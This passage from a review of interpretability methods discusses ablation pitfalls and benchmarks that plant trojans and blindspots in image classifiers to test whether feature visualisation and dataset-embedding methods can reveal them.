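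*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "downstream breakage" for cases where an ablation makes later parts of a network work worse. The size of the change also matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares setting a direction's activity to zero with setting it to its average, and treats the two as different doses. It also cites research showing that the choice of ablation affects which parts of a network appear responsible for a behaviour.

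The opposite error occurs when other parts of the network compensate for the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. When the researchers ablated the heads in one layer, a later layer seemed to take over their function. The damage from an ablation therefore matched the ablated part's measured direct contribution to the output much less closely than they expected.

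*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates the size of this compensation by subtraction. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score for the right word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for about 0.3. Someone who looked only at the 0.2 drop would underestimate how much the head normally contributes.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes one way to find backup components, which is to remove the main components first and then see which other ablations do more damage than before. This is more reliable than concluding that a feature does not matter because one ablation had no effect, but it takes many more tests.

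Editing the input largely avoids both problems with ablation. If the edited picture looks natural, the network's activity should stay closer to its ordinary range. The edit also removes the feature for the main units and their backups at the same time. But an edit can easily change something else in the picture. Because edits and ablations have different weaknesses, a researcher can be much more confident when they agree.

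### Networks with planted features

For an ordinary network, nobody knows the full list of features it relies on, so it is hard to say which method was right. Casper, Li and colleagues avoided this by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is an association between a trigger and a wrong label, which an attacker or a researcher creates by altering the training data. They used three kinds of trigger:

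| Trigger | Example | How often it produced the planted label |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted onto the photograph | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92 to 98% |
| A visual style applied to the whole photograph | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82 to 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31 to 43% |

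In the study, 1,000 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options by looking at images synthesised with nine methods. Nine groups of 100 people each saw images from a different method, and a tenth group saw images from all nine. With any single method, people chose correctly at most half the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The results for feature visualisation depended on which units Casper and colleagues visualised and how. Images of the planted label's output unit were among the most helpful when a small network generated them, but among the least helpful when a search in the Fourier basis did. Images of the ten units in the last hidden layer that most raised the label's score were less useful than those of the output unit. The researchers suggest that several units together detect a trigger, and that images of single units contain many distracting features.

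One of the best methods combined synthesis with the idea behind a dataset embedding. It synthesised patches that pushed the network towards the planted label, found real image patches with similar activation vectors, and kept those that worked best when pasted onto photographs. The last step is an intervention, like the baseball patch for the activation atlas, so we can't tell from the result how much the embedding contributed. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

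*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a later contest with the same network. One entry, which trained an image generator to produce effective patches, beat the previous best score of 49%. The contest also included four secret natural triggers. Two entries identified all four, an entry based on feature visualisation with very weak restrictions identified three, and the entry that matched synthetic patches to real ones identified one. This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because there were only four triggers and different people worked on each entry. No method had yet proved reliable at revealing visual styles.

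In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested feature visualisation on 24 ResNet-50 models known to be abnormal. They used caricatures, which are images synthesised to reproduce a model's activations on a given photograph, and measured whether each model's caricatures differed more from those of 12 normal models than the normal models' did from one another. This test detected every model with obviously unusual behaviour and all six with trojans, but only one of four that had learned from class numbers printed on the training images, and none of those trained on images with blurred faces or without one of the classes. The test compared images automatically, so an expert might notice something that it missed.

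In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained networks to have blindspots, which are recognisable kinds of image that a classifier gets wrong. They taught the networks to report whether a drawing contained a square, but mislabelled training drawings that had certain combinations of features. Their embedding method, PlaneSpot, reduces each image's activation vector to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence in its answer, and groups the images using these values.

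PlaneSpot found 88% of the blindspots on average, and only 2% of the groups it returned were false discoveries. Another method, which grouped the full activation vectors, found 79%, so using a two-dimensional map does not necessarily mean finding fewer blindspots. On real photographs, PlaneSpot found 48%, even with a more lenient definition of success. All the methods did worse when a network had more blindspots, and many failures came from merging several blindspots into one group.

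These percentages do not show whether embedding is better than feature visualisation, because Plumb and colleagues measured whether a group contained the right images, while Casper, Li and colleagues measured whether people could recognise a trigger. PlaneSpot also uses more than the embedding, since it draws on the network's confidence on images with known labels. It finds groups of images on which the network fails, but does not show which feature causes the failure.

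A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that score feature visualisation and dataset embedding separately on the same planted feature. The nearest is *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that adjusts the words of a prompt until an image generator produces pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit, then has a language model describe what the pictures have in common. They applied it to benchmarks with known misleading features, such as bird photographs in which the background correlates with the species. Other researchers have used embeddings to find the images that classifiers get wrong on such tasks. However, DEXTER's descriptions depend on the image generator and the language model as well as the classifier, so its performance does not measure feature visualisation alone.

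*Cluster Paths* (2025) uses a simple task that would suit a direct comparison of the two methods. It adds a red patch to most training pictures of cats and a blue patch to most pictures of dogs, then randomises the colours to see whether groups of activations reveal the network's dependence on them. Researchers could show the units' visualisations to some people, the map to others, and both to a third group, and ask each group what the network uses. They should also plant a feature that the network represents but does not use. Otherwise, a method that picks out every prominent feature would seem to do well.
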